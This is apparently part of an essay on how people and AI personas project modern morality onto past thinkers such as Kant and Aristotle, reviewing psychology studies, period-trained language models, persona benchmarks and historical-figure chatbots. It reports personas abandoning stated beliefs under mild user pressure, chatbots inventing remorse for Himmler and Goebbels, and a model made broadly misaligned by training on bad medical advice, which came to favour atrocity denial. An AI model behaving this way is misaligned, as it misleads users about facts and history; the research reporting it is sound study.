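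People could also make Jesus's views more like their own by deciding which of his teachings mattered most. About half of the liberals and two thirds of the conservatives said that his teachings on fellowship and on personal morality were equally important. Among the liberals, 40.7% put fellowship first and 9.1% put morality first, while for conservatives the figures were 13.6% and 20.6%. Readers of Kant make a similar choice when they call respect for persons central to his philosophy and his theory of race a detail. They can do this without misquoting him, but the choice largely determines which belief they would expect a more consistent Kant to give up.

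This was a single survey of people who had chosen to join a panel, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish what caused what. Some participants may have based their politics on their understanding of Jesus, and families and churches may have shaped both. The speech experiment makes it likely that people's own opinions have some influence on the ones they attribute to a religious figure, but it does not show how much of the 0.70 correlation this influence explains.

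### The good true self

Other experiments concern how people decide which of someone's conflicting traits is the real one. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to believe that even strangers have a morally good "true self."

In their first study, 130 participants read short descriptions of people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. One description was about a person's treatment of ethnic minorities. Participants could attribute each change to the person's true self (the deepest, most essential part of them), to a surface self (things the person had learned from society or from others), or to neither. They attributed improvements to the true self more often than they did deteriorations.

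In the second study, 201 liberals and conservatives read about people who changed in ways that one side or the other would welcome, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from atheist to religious. For each person, participants rated how far "there was always something deep within them calling them to" the new way of life. Participants were more likely to see the true self emerging in changes that fitted their own politics.

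Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. They measured effects with partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in answers associated with one factor after setting the others aside. The effect of whether a change was good or bad fell from 0.39 in the original study to 0.20 in the replication, so it is real but was probably overestimated at first. The effect of participants' politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Lee and Feldman had let people call themselves independent instead of making everyone choose a side, which they expected to reduce noise, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

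Lee and Feldman describe earlier research that found a consistent tendency to see the true self as good across several cultures and among misanthropes, so the effect does not seem to be limited to Americans or to cheerful people. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists Lee and Feldman's study as the only recorded attempt to replicate the 2014 studies and marks it as successful.

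A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* points out that people believe in a good true self in others as well as in themselves. This suggests that the belief is not just self-flattery, and that people could apply it to a philosopher whom they have no personal reason to defend.

### Why an enlightened Kant feels like the real Kant

Joshua Knobe, one of the psychologists behind the 2014 studies, had earlier discussed Mark Pierpont, who was attracted to men but belonged to the "ex-gay" movement. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's suggestion that people's opinions about the real Pierpont depend on whether they think a gay life is worth living. It also quotes Noah Millman's reply. He would bet that, from Pierpont's own point of view, the real Pierpont was the one in conflict, and that both his desires and his repression came from him rather than from the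 devil or society.

Kant's principle of respect for persons and his ranking of races conflict in a similar way, at least if he was an inconsistent universalist. Most modern readers admire the principle and are appalled by the ranking. If they judge Kant as participants judged the strangers, they will see the principle as his deepest conviction and the ranking as something he absorbed from Hume, travellers' reports and eighteenth-century Europe. This is close to what the experimenters meant by a surface self, and it is what people mean when they call a philosopher's prejudices "of his time".

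These readers would feel that the real Kant had emerged if he resolved the conflict by dropping the ranking, but that something had corrupted him if he restricted the principle to white people. Both changes would make him equally consistent. A reader who approved of the ranking might have the opposite reaction. Kant's texts seem to support Millman's answer better, since Kant developed his theory of race himself and defended it in print against Forster.

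This prediction about Kant's readers is based on experiments with short descriptions of strangers. Scholars who have studied Kant for decades have much more evidence to work from, although they may also care more about the result.

The feeling that a change has left someone intact is also unreliable. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments in which people said that someone would change more by losing their moral traits than by losing personality traits such as shyness. By that standard, an egalitarian Kant ought to seem like a different man, but he may not, because people think they are uncovering a good trait he had all along. The feeling therefore cannot show whether Kant's own commitments would have led him to the new opinion, which an extrapolation has to show.

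Even a plain description of what Kant cared about may depend on the reader's own moral views. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) examines cases in which people's moral judgments affect their beliefs about what someone values. So "Kant valued humanity above everything else" can sound like a report of his texts while also expressing what the reader finds best in them.

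These experiments give readers a reason to distrust their sense that Kleingeld's Kant is the more authentic one. They don't count against her argument that Kant gave up his ranking of races in the 1790s. Her evidence is what he wrote about colonialism, and its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the conclusion to be true.

### Thinking the past more moral than it was

People can also misjudge a past thinker by misjudging the period they lived in. In 2023 the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert described an "illusion of moral decline", the belief that earlier generations were kinder and more honest than people today. Surveys repeated over many years do not support this belief, since people have consistently rated the morality of their contemporaries at about the same level.

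In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation could weaken the illusion. In a preregistered study of 240 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned 121 to Talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1930, and 119 to a current model, GPT-5.5.

Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then talked to their model and played a guessing game. For each of four unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her, they predicted whether the model would call this good or bad and what reason it would give. They had up to three attempts per sentence, with feedback after each. They then talked to the model again and repeated the ratings.

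Talking to Talkie lowered the average rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 and left the rating of people today roughly unchanged. Participants in this group initially rated people in the past 0.80 points higher than people today, but by the end the gap had disappeared. In the group that used GPT-5.5, the gap shrank only from 0.61 to 0.54. The two groups' changes differed by 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

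The illusion of moral decline makes past people seem better than us, whereas projection makes them seem like us. The illusion also concerns how much a whole society cared about kindness, rather than what any one member believed. A reader could therefore believe that Kant's contemporaries were kinder than we are and still report his ranking of races accurately, or think the eighteenth century was brutal and still be sure that Kant was an egalitarian at heart. But the two errors can support each other, because someone who imagines a gentler past will be less surprised to find modern moral views there.

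The experiment may also have replaced one error with another. The twelve sentences in the pool covered contested subjects such as interracial marriage, same-sex relations and contraception, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of them. Yakura and colleagues accept that these subjects may have driven part of the change. If so, some participants may have taken disapproval of interracial marriage in 1930 as evidence that people then cared less about kindness. But those people may have valued kindness as much as we do and had different ideas about what it required. Judging how much they valued it by our ideas of what it requires would be a form of presentism.

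The experiment has other limits. Participants knew they were talking to a historical model, the two models differed in size and style as well as in date, and participants gave their second ratings only minutes after the conversation. Talkie also does not perfectly reflect the views of its period. Eight of the sentences came from old Gallup polls, and Talkie's answers matched the direction of public opinion in the earliest available poll on only five of them.

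The guessing game suggests that people can learn to predict opinions they do not share. Counting each participant's best attempts, the average score was 4.27 out of 5 for Talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. Having three attempts with feedback made the task fairly easy, but someone extrapolating Aristotle has no one to tell them when a guess is wrong.

In the free conversations, participants often pointed out to Talkie that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. Many modern readers would like to put the same objection to Kant. Talkie's answers could not show how Kant would have responded, and neither could the studies of God, Jesus and strangers, which measured the opinions of living people.

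Yakura and colleagues propose a study that would come closer. It would involve training a model further on one person's writings up to a certain date and testing it on that person's later writings. For Kant, the training could stop in 1792, and the test would be whether the model predicts his attack on colonialism in 1795. Talkie would be a poor starting point because text published before 1930 includes *Toward Perpetual Peace* and more than a century of commentary on it. The underlying model's training data would also have to stop in 1792. Even a successful prediction would show only what Kant was likely to write next in the Europe he lived in, not what he would have concluded with better information or more consistent beliefs.

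## Experiments with language models that speak for the past

A language model that speaks as Kant can misrepresent him in at least three ways. It can give him present-day moral views, such as having him call all races equal in a year when he was teaching the opposite. It can exaggerate how strange the past was, so that he raises race in every conversation. Or it can state his view accurately and then abandon it as soon as the user objects. This last failure is the easiest to mistake for extrapolation, because Kant seems to have reconsidered.

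### Personas under challenge

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether playing a historical character changes only what a model says or also what it treats as true. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and repeated the main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Both are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The fifteen personas did not include Aristotle or Kant. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Machiavelli, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist.

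For each persona, another model wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the person would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". The model also wrote 120 false statements that the person would have rejected, on matching topics. Comparing the two sets shows whether a persona has taken on Darwin's errors or just become more likely to accept false statements in general.

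The researchers created the personas in four ways. They gave the model written instructions describing the character, placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers before the conversation, or used ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The fourth and most thorough method, Open Character Training, began with a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to give answers that fitted this document rather than its usual ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

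Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to look inside the model. A model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers, and the probe is a simple classifier that learns from 800 true and 800 false statements to tell the two apart by these numbers. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, while Open Character Training raised them by 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may partly measure how plausible a sentence sounds.

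They therefore tested behaviour too. They had the persona assert one of its era's false beliefs in the first person, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the persona defended the belief in its reply. The table gives the percentage of these beliefs that the personas defended.

| How the persona was made | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.2% | 17.3% |
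| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 41.6% |

Personas made with instructions or biographical examples, without training, defended their beliefs even less often. This matters in practice because written instructions are the easiest way to make a persona.

The personas gave way even though they had taken on the role. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character 98% of the time, and it often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. A user talking to the Darwin persona would therefore see what looks like Darwin politely changing his mind.

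### What a retraction shows

Perhaps the real Darwin would have reconsidered. His persona's instructions described a modest naturalist who acknowledges uncertainty, and such a man might well hesitate when told that experts disagreed.

But the pattern of retractions suggests that they come from the model rather than from Darwin. The fine-tuned Llama personas defended 64.9% of the statements that their era believed and that are still true, compared with 14.2% of those that have turned out false. A Victorian naturalist could not have sorted his beliefs this way, because he did not know which ones later science would refute, but the model was trained on that science. The probe supports this explanation, since personas defended about 7% of the statements that the probe scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those it scored one above. The correlation was modest (0.21), but it was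 positive for fourteen of the fifteen personas.

The challenge also names no expert and gives no evidence, so the persona has no argument to reflect on. Forster gave Kant several pages of detailed objections, and Kant replied by defending his theory of race. If a Kant persona dropped the ranking of races after hearing only that many experts disagree, it would concede far more than Kant did, even though the challenge was much weaker. The concession would most likely come from what the model learned from modern text.

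A persona that defends its beliefs when challenged is not necessarily more accurate. Open Character Training also made the Llama personas defend 13.5% of the falsehoods that the person would have rejected, up from 0.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody knows how often the real Darwin would have stood by each belief, so there is no correct rate to aim for. What a persona defends also depends on its constitution. If a Kant persona's constitution said that he valued humanity above everything else, the persona would probably defend that, although scholars disagree about whether it is true of him.

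The challenge mentions unnamed experts but does not reveal what the user thinks. A student who tells an Aristotle persona that she finds slavery abhorrent applies a different kind of pressure, and the results do not show how the persona would respond to it.

### Facts, morals and harmful characters

How far these findings apply to slavery or race depends on how many of the statements were moral. Sturgeon and colleagues do not give a number, but their instructions for writing Darwin's statements suggest that most were factual. They asked for claims that are false by modern scientific or historical consensus, such as superseded theories and medical errors, and ruled out religious claims, aesthetic claims and anything still open to debate. However, their suitable examples included "social/philosophical assumptions since overturned", so some statements may have been moral.

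These instructions would fit Aristotle's factual premise, that some people cannot deliberate, fairly well, but they would not fit his moral premise, that it is just to own such people, because no scientific consensus addresses it. We can therefore learn something from the study about how a persona might handle the factual premise, but very little about the moral one. One might guess that a persona would abandon a defence of slavery even faster than a belief in the aether, because developers usually train models to avoid endorsing cruelty.

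The experiment also included models with a bad but non-historical character. Training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A version of Llama trained this way defended 56% of the false statements it had made across thirteen subjects. Its probe scores rose most for denials of historical atrocities (0.29) and praise for the people who committed them (0.27).

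One of the thirteen subjects was pseudoscientific hierarchy, including the claim that race determines innate intelligence, which resembles what Kant taught. Scores for these claims rose by 0.13 in Llama and by 0.05 in Qwen 3 8B. In Llama, training on bad medical advice therefore made these claims register as true more than role-play training did for the errors of Darwin and the others, though the comparison is rough because the statements were different. A misaligned model would still imitate Kant poorly, because it has become more likely to excuse atrocities in general, whereas Kant combined his ranking of races with an unusually demanding moral theory.

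### Exaggerating the difference

*Chronologic* tests whether models can write what someone in a particular setting might have written. Its 866 questions come from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, and each describes the writer or publication to imitate. In one, the model must say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, answering as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the initiative themselves, well before Macaulay's minute on the subject. An answer that gave Macaulay much of the credit, as a British government commission had in 1882, would suit the period but not Basu.

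For questions like this, a judge model compares each new answer with authentic passages and with weaker alternatives. The researchers set the scale so that genuine passages would average 90. The best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. Both scored above 90 on filling gaps in period texts and on questions of knowledge and inference. Models have improved quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 26.0 on the writing tasks. Human readers agreed with the scoring method on 69% of the pairs they compared, about as often as they agreed with each other.

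The latest models are good at period style. When GPT-6 Astra writes a text as if in 1884, a separate dating program usually dates it to within about four years of that. But the models still tend to exaggerate whatever departs from present norms. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they should not, and women are too pious. The researchers noticed this by reading the answers and did not measure how often it happens.

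An Aristotle persona with this tendency might speak of slaves with nothing but contempt. It would leave out his remark that a master can be friends with a slave insofar as the slave is a human being, and the instructions in his will to free some of his own slaves. Such a persona would not import modern morality, but it would still be less like Aristotle, because it would reduce him to the views that offend us. It would also make extrapolation look too easy. A persona that began with a crude defence of slavery could appear to reason its way out of it, because that defence is easier to refute than the one Aristotle gave.

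Models can often detect their own failures of this kind. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own low-scoring answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Developers could use this to filter out some caricatures before students see them.

Sounding authentic is a separate skill from getting the content right. After researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on period prose, its style scored as more human on a program that distinguishes human from machine writing, rising from 11.9 to 88.4. But its score on filling gaps in the texts fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

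### Models trained only on old text

One way to keep present morality out of a persona is to train the model on nothing written after a certain date. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected English texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them books from Harvard's libraries. They removed later additions such as library stamps and web addresses, which left 54 billion tokens (words and parts of words). They then trained TypewriterLM from scratch on these texts to predict each next token. Talkie-1930, the model from the guessing game, is larger and has a later cutoff. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did the same for Polish, training three small models on about 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, with about $104 spent on computer rental.

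These models lack knowledge of later events. When the largest Polish model completed a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the date as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one. The mistakes are reassuring about the training data, but the model replaced unfamiliar subjects with the closest ones in that data and gave no sign of doing so. A period-trained model asked about a modern moral idea might do the same without the user noticing.

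Some later knowledge gets in anyway, often because of how libraries record dates. A catalogue may list every volume of a series under the year the series began. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the likely source to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Translations cause a similar problem. Kocur excluded about 2.5% of the Polish collection and later found that some of the remaining literary works were newer translations. Known or possible later text of this kind made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The problem would be worse for Aristotle, since an English translation of the *Politics* catalogued by the date of the original could reflect a translator's choices from any century.

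To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events. The question-answering versions of TypewriterLM showed some real knowledge of at most 0.6% of the events after 1913, and Talkie-1930 of 0.9% of those after 1930. But TypewriterLM could say something correct about only a fifth of the events before its cutoff, and Talkie about half, so the low figures partly reflect how little the models can recall. The test also covers only events, and Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in too. These are harder to find, because a slightly too modern opinion of women is less obvious than a mention of the Civil Rights Act.

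### How modern attitudes can return

Modern attitudes can also enter after this training. A newly trained model only continues the text it is given, so developers usually teach it to hold a conversation through instruction tuning, which uses sample questions and answers. A modern model often writes or grades these samples. Luo and colleagues argue that this brings back modern ways of writing and thinking, even if no sample mentions a fact from after the period.

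*Chronologic* compares an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the contraction of the heart's ventricle the "real cause" of blood flow, with a present-day language model, which calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". Both phrases use words that existed in 1888, but the modern one allows for other causes. Moral vocabulary can also introduce modern assumptions. A persona that says "enslaved people" where people of its period would have said "slaves" suggests that slavery is something done to people rather than part of what they are, which is close to the point Aristotle disputed.

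For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted a sample answer only if its words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". This rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern preferences could still affect the samples. The present-day model Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand, and separate automated judges chose which samples to keep. If these judges favoured fair-minded answers, the tuned model could have learned to sound more fair-minded than the books it was trained on, while still using their vocabulary.

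Kocur avoided the problem by leaving out instruction tuning, so the Polish models only continue text. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them produced hostile newspaper columns. One described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the period, and the other invented population statistics that contradicted each other. This prompt made such writing likely. With neutral prompts, the largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in about 12% of its continuations. Of the 32 mentions checked by hand, Kocur judged 3 to be prejudiced. Kocur argues that suppressing such output would make the models less useful to historians, but advises against offering the models to the public without a filter and a clear explanation. A museum that follows this advice has to decide how much of the period's prejudice to show visitors.

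Period training also makes a model much worse at answering questions. On the writing tasks in *Chronologic*, the conversational version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. Talkie did best on a different test, which measures how much probability a model gives to authentic answers compared with false or anachronistic ones. That test could not include commercial models because their makers do not reveal the probabilities. A large modern model is therefore probably the better choice for producing one convincing passage from 1880, but an improved version of Talkie may be more useful for learning which opinions were common then.

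### A period's voice and a thinker's

Even a flawless model trained on a period's texts would have learned from everyone whose writing survived and reached the collection. About four fifths of Kocur's text comes from one digital library in Kraków, and most of the documents are newspaper and magazine issues. The models produce roughly the average voice of that press, weighted by what one institution kept and scanned.

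An average can also differ from every individual in it. The training data for a German model with a 1788 cutoff would include both Forster's article on race and Kant's reply. Asked about race, the model might give Forster's opinion, Kant's, or a compromise that neither man held. It would help to tell the model to answer as Kant, but perhaps not enough. *Chronologic* reports that GPT-5.4's score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it was given the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer. The model was clearly using the descriptions, but answers aimed at the wrong writer still earned most of the original score.

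Training a model only on Aristotle would not work either, because his surviving works come to roughly a million words. Using a common rule of thumb, Kocur calculates that a million words are enough for a model with about 100,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest of the Polish models has 47 million parameters. Any model that speaks fluently as Aristotle has therefore learned most of its language from other people.

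Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well language models preserve the differences between individual philosophers. They used living philosophers, whose opinions are on record. They gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialities and where they took their doctorates, and had the models answer a survey of 100 philosophical questions on their behalf. The real philosophers' answers to a given question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated answers.

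The models also relied on stereotypes. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations, the average difference was 69 points. Some exaggeration is expected, because a profile contains little information and Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most likely answer each time. If slightly more than half of a group holds a view, a model that always gives the most likely answer will attribute that view to the whole group. But when a persona states this guess confidently in the first person, the user can't tell how many similar people would disagree.

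Shi and Haupt warn that simulations of this kind can create an "artificial consensus". If ninety out of a hundred simulated Kant scholars say that Kant would have dropped his ranking of races with more thought, this might be one model's guess repeated ninety times. Asking a single Kant persona a hundred times would be no better. The models were least accurate on questions where personal conviction matters most, such as immortality, politics and capital punishment, and did best on questions where philosophers mostly agree, such as whether other minds exist. Training one model on real answers from an earlier survey made the links between its answers more realistic, but the model then gave every simulated philosopher the same answer to fifteen of the questions.

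### Fidelity and reflection

A perfect score on *Chronologic* would show that a model can reproduce the views a thinker started from, but not that it can predict how reflection would change them. *Chronologic* can score an answer written for Basu because Basu's own words exist to compare it with, but no such text exists for an Aristotle who has watched freed slaves manage their own affairs for twenty years.

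The two aims can even conflict. A faithful persona of Kant in 1788 should answer Forster as Kant did. The user can get a different answer only by telling the persona to reflect, and the model then selects which of Kant's beliefs to revise, a choice that no benchmark checks.

Like Talkie, a large modern model has almost certainly been trained on *Toward Perpetual Peace* and commentary on it. If it predicts that Kant would have become an egalitarian, it may only be repeating what later authors wrote. Luo and colleagues call this problem "lookahead bias."

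## Chatbots built to speak for particular thinkers

Chatbots that speak as named historical figures became popular in early 2023. Journalists, developers and philosophers have since published what some of these chatbots said about the figures' worst opinions. Most of this evidence comes from single conversations.

### Apologies from Nazis

In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer, released Historical Figures Chat, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to imitate more than 20,000 people. Apple's store listed it under education. The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* quotes the app's version of Heinrich Himmler, who organized the Holocaust, as saying, "I have come to regret the terrible acts that were committed in my name". According to Vice, the app's version of the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels claimed to feel very bad about the "persecution of the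 Jews", and its version of Stalin expressed regret for not spending more time making sure Soviet citizens were treated equally.

Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the app's Henry Ford about his antisemitism. The bot replied that the anti-Jewish articles Ford had published "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them" (The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*). The Washington Post reports that the bot also told him Ford's reputation as an antisemite came from "a few isolated incidents".

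The Jerusalem Post reported that the Himmler and Goebbels bots both denied any part in the Holocaust. In a conversation quoted by Israel National News, the Himmler bot admitted to overseeing only "some aspects" of it and then called it "something I deeply regret". Anyone can check the denials against the historical record, but the regret is harder to check because a defender of the app could call it an extrapolation of what Himmler would think after long reflection. But the app specified no such change in Himmler, and it had little evidence to base one on. In a 1943 speech to SS officers, the real Himmler described the killing of the Jews as a moral duty.

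The bots also express remorse in suspiciously similar ways. Cooper said it was as if they had all "hired the same PR consultants". If the bots had drawn on what each man believed, we would expect Stalin and Ford to reflect differently. The remorse more likely comes from GPT-3 itself. The Forward reports that when someone pointed out online that the model flagged controversial content, the developer acknowledged this as a limitation.

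Ford's case is complicated because he did apologize. In 1927, during a libel suit, he signed a public retraction of the articles, drafted for him by a Jewish community leader. Historians doubt that he meant it, and in 1938 he accepted a medal from the Nazi government. The app gave its characters no date, which matters because a bot expressing regret could be faithful to what Ford had said in public by 1928 but would be false to the Ford of 1921.

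One genuine conversation can show that a chatbot attributes remorse to someone who never expressed any, but not how often this happens. Cooper asked about Ford's antisemitism because he expected the app to fail there, and users shared the replies that shocked them most. Replies without remorse also shocked people and spread. Know Your Meme's *Historical Figures Chat* records a tweet in which the app's Osama bin Laden defended the attacks of 11 September 2001. It got over 12,000 likes, about as many as one showing a remorseful Himmler. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose the figures and questions in advance, ask each question many times and count every answer. The persona experiments with Darwin and others did something like this, but mostly for factual beliefs. A rate for this app would tell us little about the much stronger models of 2026.

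### Roosevelt's stories and Hamilton's omissions

Newer systems are designed to keep their characters closer to the documents. *The Living Library* describes the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's chatbot, which visitors can ask about things Roosevelt never knew, such as social media. One language model looks for a similar theme from his time, selects one of 108 prepared stories and searches his letters and books for related passages. Another model uses this material to answer in his voice. The developers wanted to avoid both invented answers and dull refusals.

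This method ties the answer to things Roosevelt did, but on a moral question the choice of story may decide the answer. In 1901 Roosevelt invited the black educator Booker T. Washington to dinner at the White House, which outraged many white Southerners. In 1906 he discharged 167 black soldiers without trial over a shooting in Brownsville, Texas. If a visitor asked what he would think of racism today, a system could answer truthfully from either story, but the two answers would give very different impressions of him. A persona can therefore make a presentist correction just by selecting which true stories to tell.

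Thomas (2026) gives a real example of selective truth in *The Miranda Hypothesis*, a talk to AI engineers. When a leading model was asked to give its position on slavery as Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, it called slavery "a moral contradiction I have opposed throughout my public life", mentioned Hamilton's membership of the New York Manumission Society and urged a move towards abolition.

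Hamilton did belong to that society, which campaigned against slavery. But the historian working with Thomas objected that the answer leaves out parts of a disputed record. Hamilton handled transactions involving enslaved people for his in-laws and clients, and he depended on a political coalition that included slaveholders, whom he did not publicly oppose. Historians disagree about how much this counts against him. Because the persona says "throughout", a student who does not already know about the disagreement would not learn of it from the answer.

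However, the real Hamilton might have left out the transactions too, since politicians seldom volunteer such things, so an answer can be in character and still mislead. The designer of a first-person persona has to choose between what the man would have said about himself and what the student needs to know about him. A note outside the character's speech may be the only way to provide both.

### The Miranda hypothesis

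Thomas attributes the answer to *Hamilton*, Lin-Manuel Miranda's 2015 musical, which presents its hero as one of a group of young revolutionaries opposed to slavery. He hypothesizes that a model's training data contains far more later portrayals of a famous person than writings by that person. The model learns from all of it without giving a letter from 1789 more weight than a tweet from 2019, and produces a blend that doesn't match the person at any point in their life. Further training could make this worse, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer the musical's version of Hamilton.

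He supports the idea with a story about people. After the musical opened, visitors to the Schuyler Mansion in Albany, the family home of Hamilton's wife, arrived believing the Schuylers had three daughters, because three appear on stage. Her parents had fifteen children, eight of whom survived to adulthood.

Portrayals like this may well influence models, but the slavery answer is weak evidence that they do. Thomas compares the material about the musical with the *Federalist Papers*, about 175,000 words, but Hamilton's collected papers fill 27 volumes. Ron Chernow's 2004 biography, on which Miranda based the musical, already portrayed Hamilton as a committed abolitionist, so the model could have learned this from the biography. It might also have condemned slavery because its developers trained it to. Asking a John Jay persona the same question could help separate these explanations, because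 Jay led the Manumission Society, owned slaves and barely features in the musical. If Jay's persona also leaves out the awkward facts, the musical is probably not the main cause.

Thomas has designed an experiment on a different figure, Abraham Lincoln, whose position changed quickly. The historian Rick Halpern helped to build it. A model will speak as Lincoln at four moments:

- in 1847, as a congressman attacking President Polk's war with Mexico;
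- in 1858, as a candidate who opposed slavery but told an audience in Charleston, Illinois, that he did not favour citizenship for black people;
- in 1860, when he promised to leave slavery alone where it existed;
- in 1862–65, as the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation.

For each moment, the model will receive Lincoln's own writings from the time, a modern biography, or only the date. Each time, it will answer the same five questions on subjects such as equality and the president's power to make war, for a total of 60 answers. The historian will score them without knowing which source the model had. Anachronism counts for 40% of the score, consistency with the documents for 35%, and awareness of what Lincoln could have known for 25%. An answer gets no credit for sounding like Lincoln, because a model can imitate his style while reasoning from ideas he did not yet have.

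Thomas predicts that a Lincoln chatbot will be most anachronistic when given only a date and least anachronistic when given Lincoln's own writings. He expects a biography to make its answers deceptively coherent, since a biographer knows what happened later. In an example with only the date, the chatbot, speaking as Lincoln in 1847, defended a president's power to act without Congress and said that "history has vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union". The real Lincoln wrote in February 1848 that the Constitution gave Congress the power to make war so that no one man could impose it on the country.

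The answers for 1858 are the most relevant to moral correction. A persona of Lincoln in 1858 that expressed his 1865 opinions would attribute real opinions to him too early. Reading Kant's later views back into the *Groundwork* is the same mistake.

One weakness of the design is that it collects only five answers for each combination of moment and source, although language models often vary from one attempt to the next. The score for documentary consistency also seems to favour a model that has received documents over one that has not. Thomas (2026) discussed the experiment in a February talk, *The Halpern Memo*, but said he had no results, and none appear to have come out by early December 2026.

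### Dennett's experts

After training GPT-3 on Kant, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby tested a bot of Daniel Dennett, who was best known for his work on consciousness. Dennett, then still alive, agreed to take part and could object to the bot's answers. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* (2022), Strasser said that one attraction of Dennett was that they could ask him what he thought of the results.

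*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an experiment that trained GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings. Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions. The researchers collected four answers to each question from the model, without picking the best ones, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

| Participants | Number | Average correct | Expected from guessing |
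|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| People from a research platform | 98 | 1.2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The team had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. Nobody got all ten.

A reader who mistook the machine's answer for Dennett's did not necessarily get his philosophy wrong, since the machine may have stated his view correctly. Dennett thought most of the machine's answers were "pretty good" and would have accepted a few as they stood, but he thought others were nonsense or misunderstandings of his views. The experts had most trouble with a question about whether we could build a robot with beliefs and desires. Vice prints two of the answers, one by Dennett and one by GPT-3. According to one, some existing robots have beliefs; according to the other, today's smart machines do not, so a reader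 who confused the two would get Dennett's opinion of existing machines backwards.

The model could also contradict itself. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, asked it four times what Dennett would say about whether an AI could have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no, so someone who asked only once could have got either. The researchers thought Dennett would say that the concept itself is misleading, but none of the answers did.

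Present-day models are much better than GPT-3 and would probably fool experts more often. If experts could identify Dennett's own words only about half the time, a Kant scholar's feeling that a bot sounds like Kant is poor evidence that Kant would have agreed with it. Dennett could at least separate the good answers from the bad. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) reports that he died in 2024 and that the team deleted the bot, as they had promised him.

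### Singer and his representative

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher known for his defence of animals, has a chatbot that anyone can use. Sankalpa Ghose built it with Singer's help and released it in autumn 2024. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant passages from a library of Singer's writings and interviews, and a language model uses them to reply.

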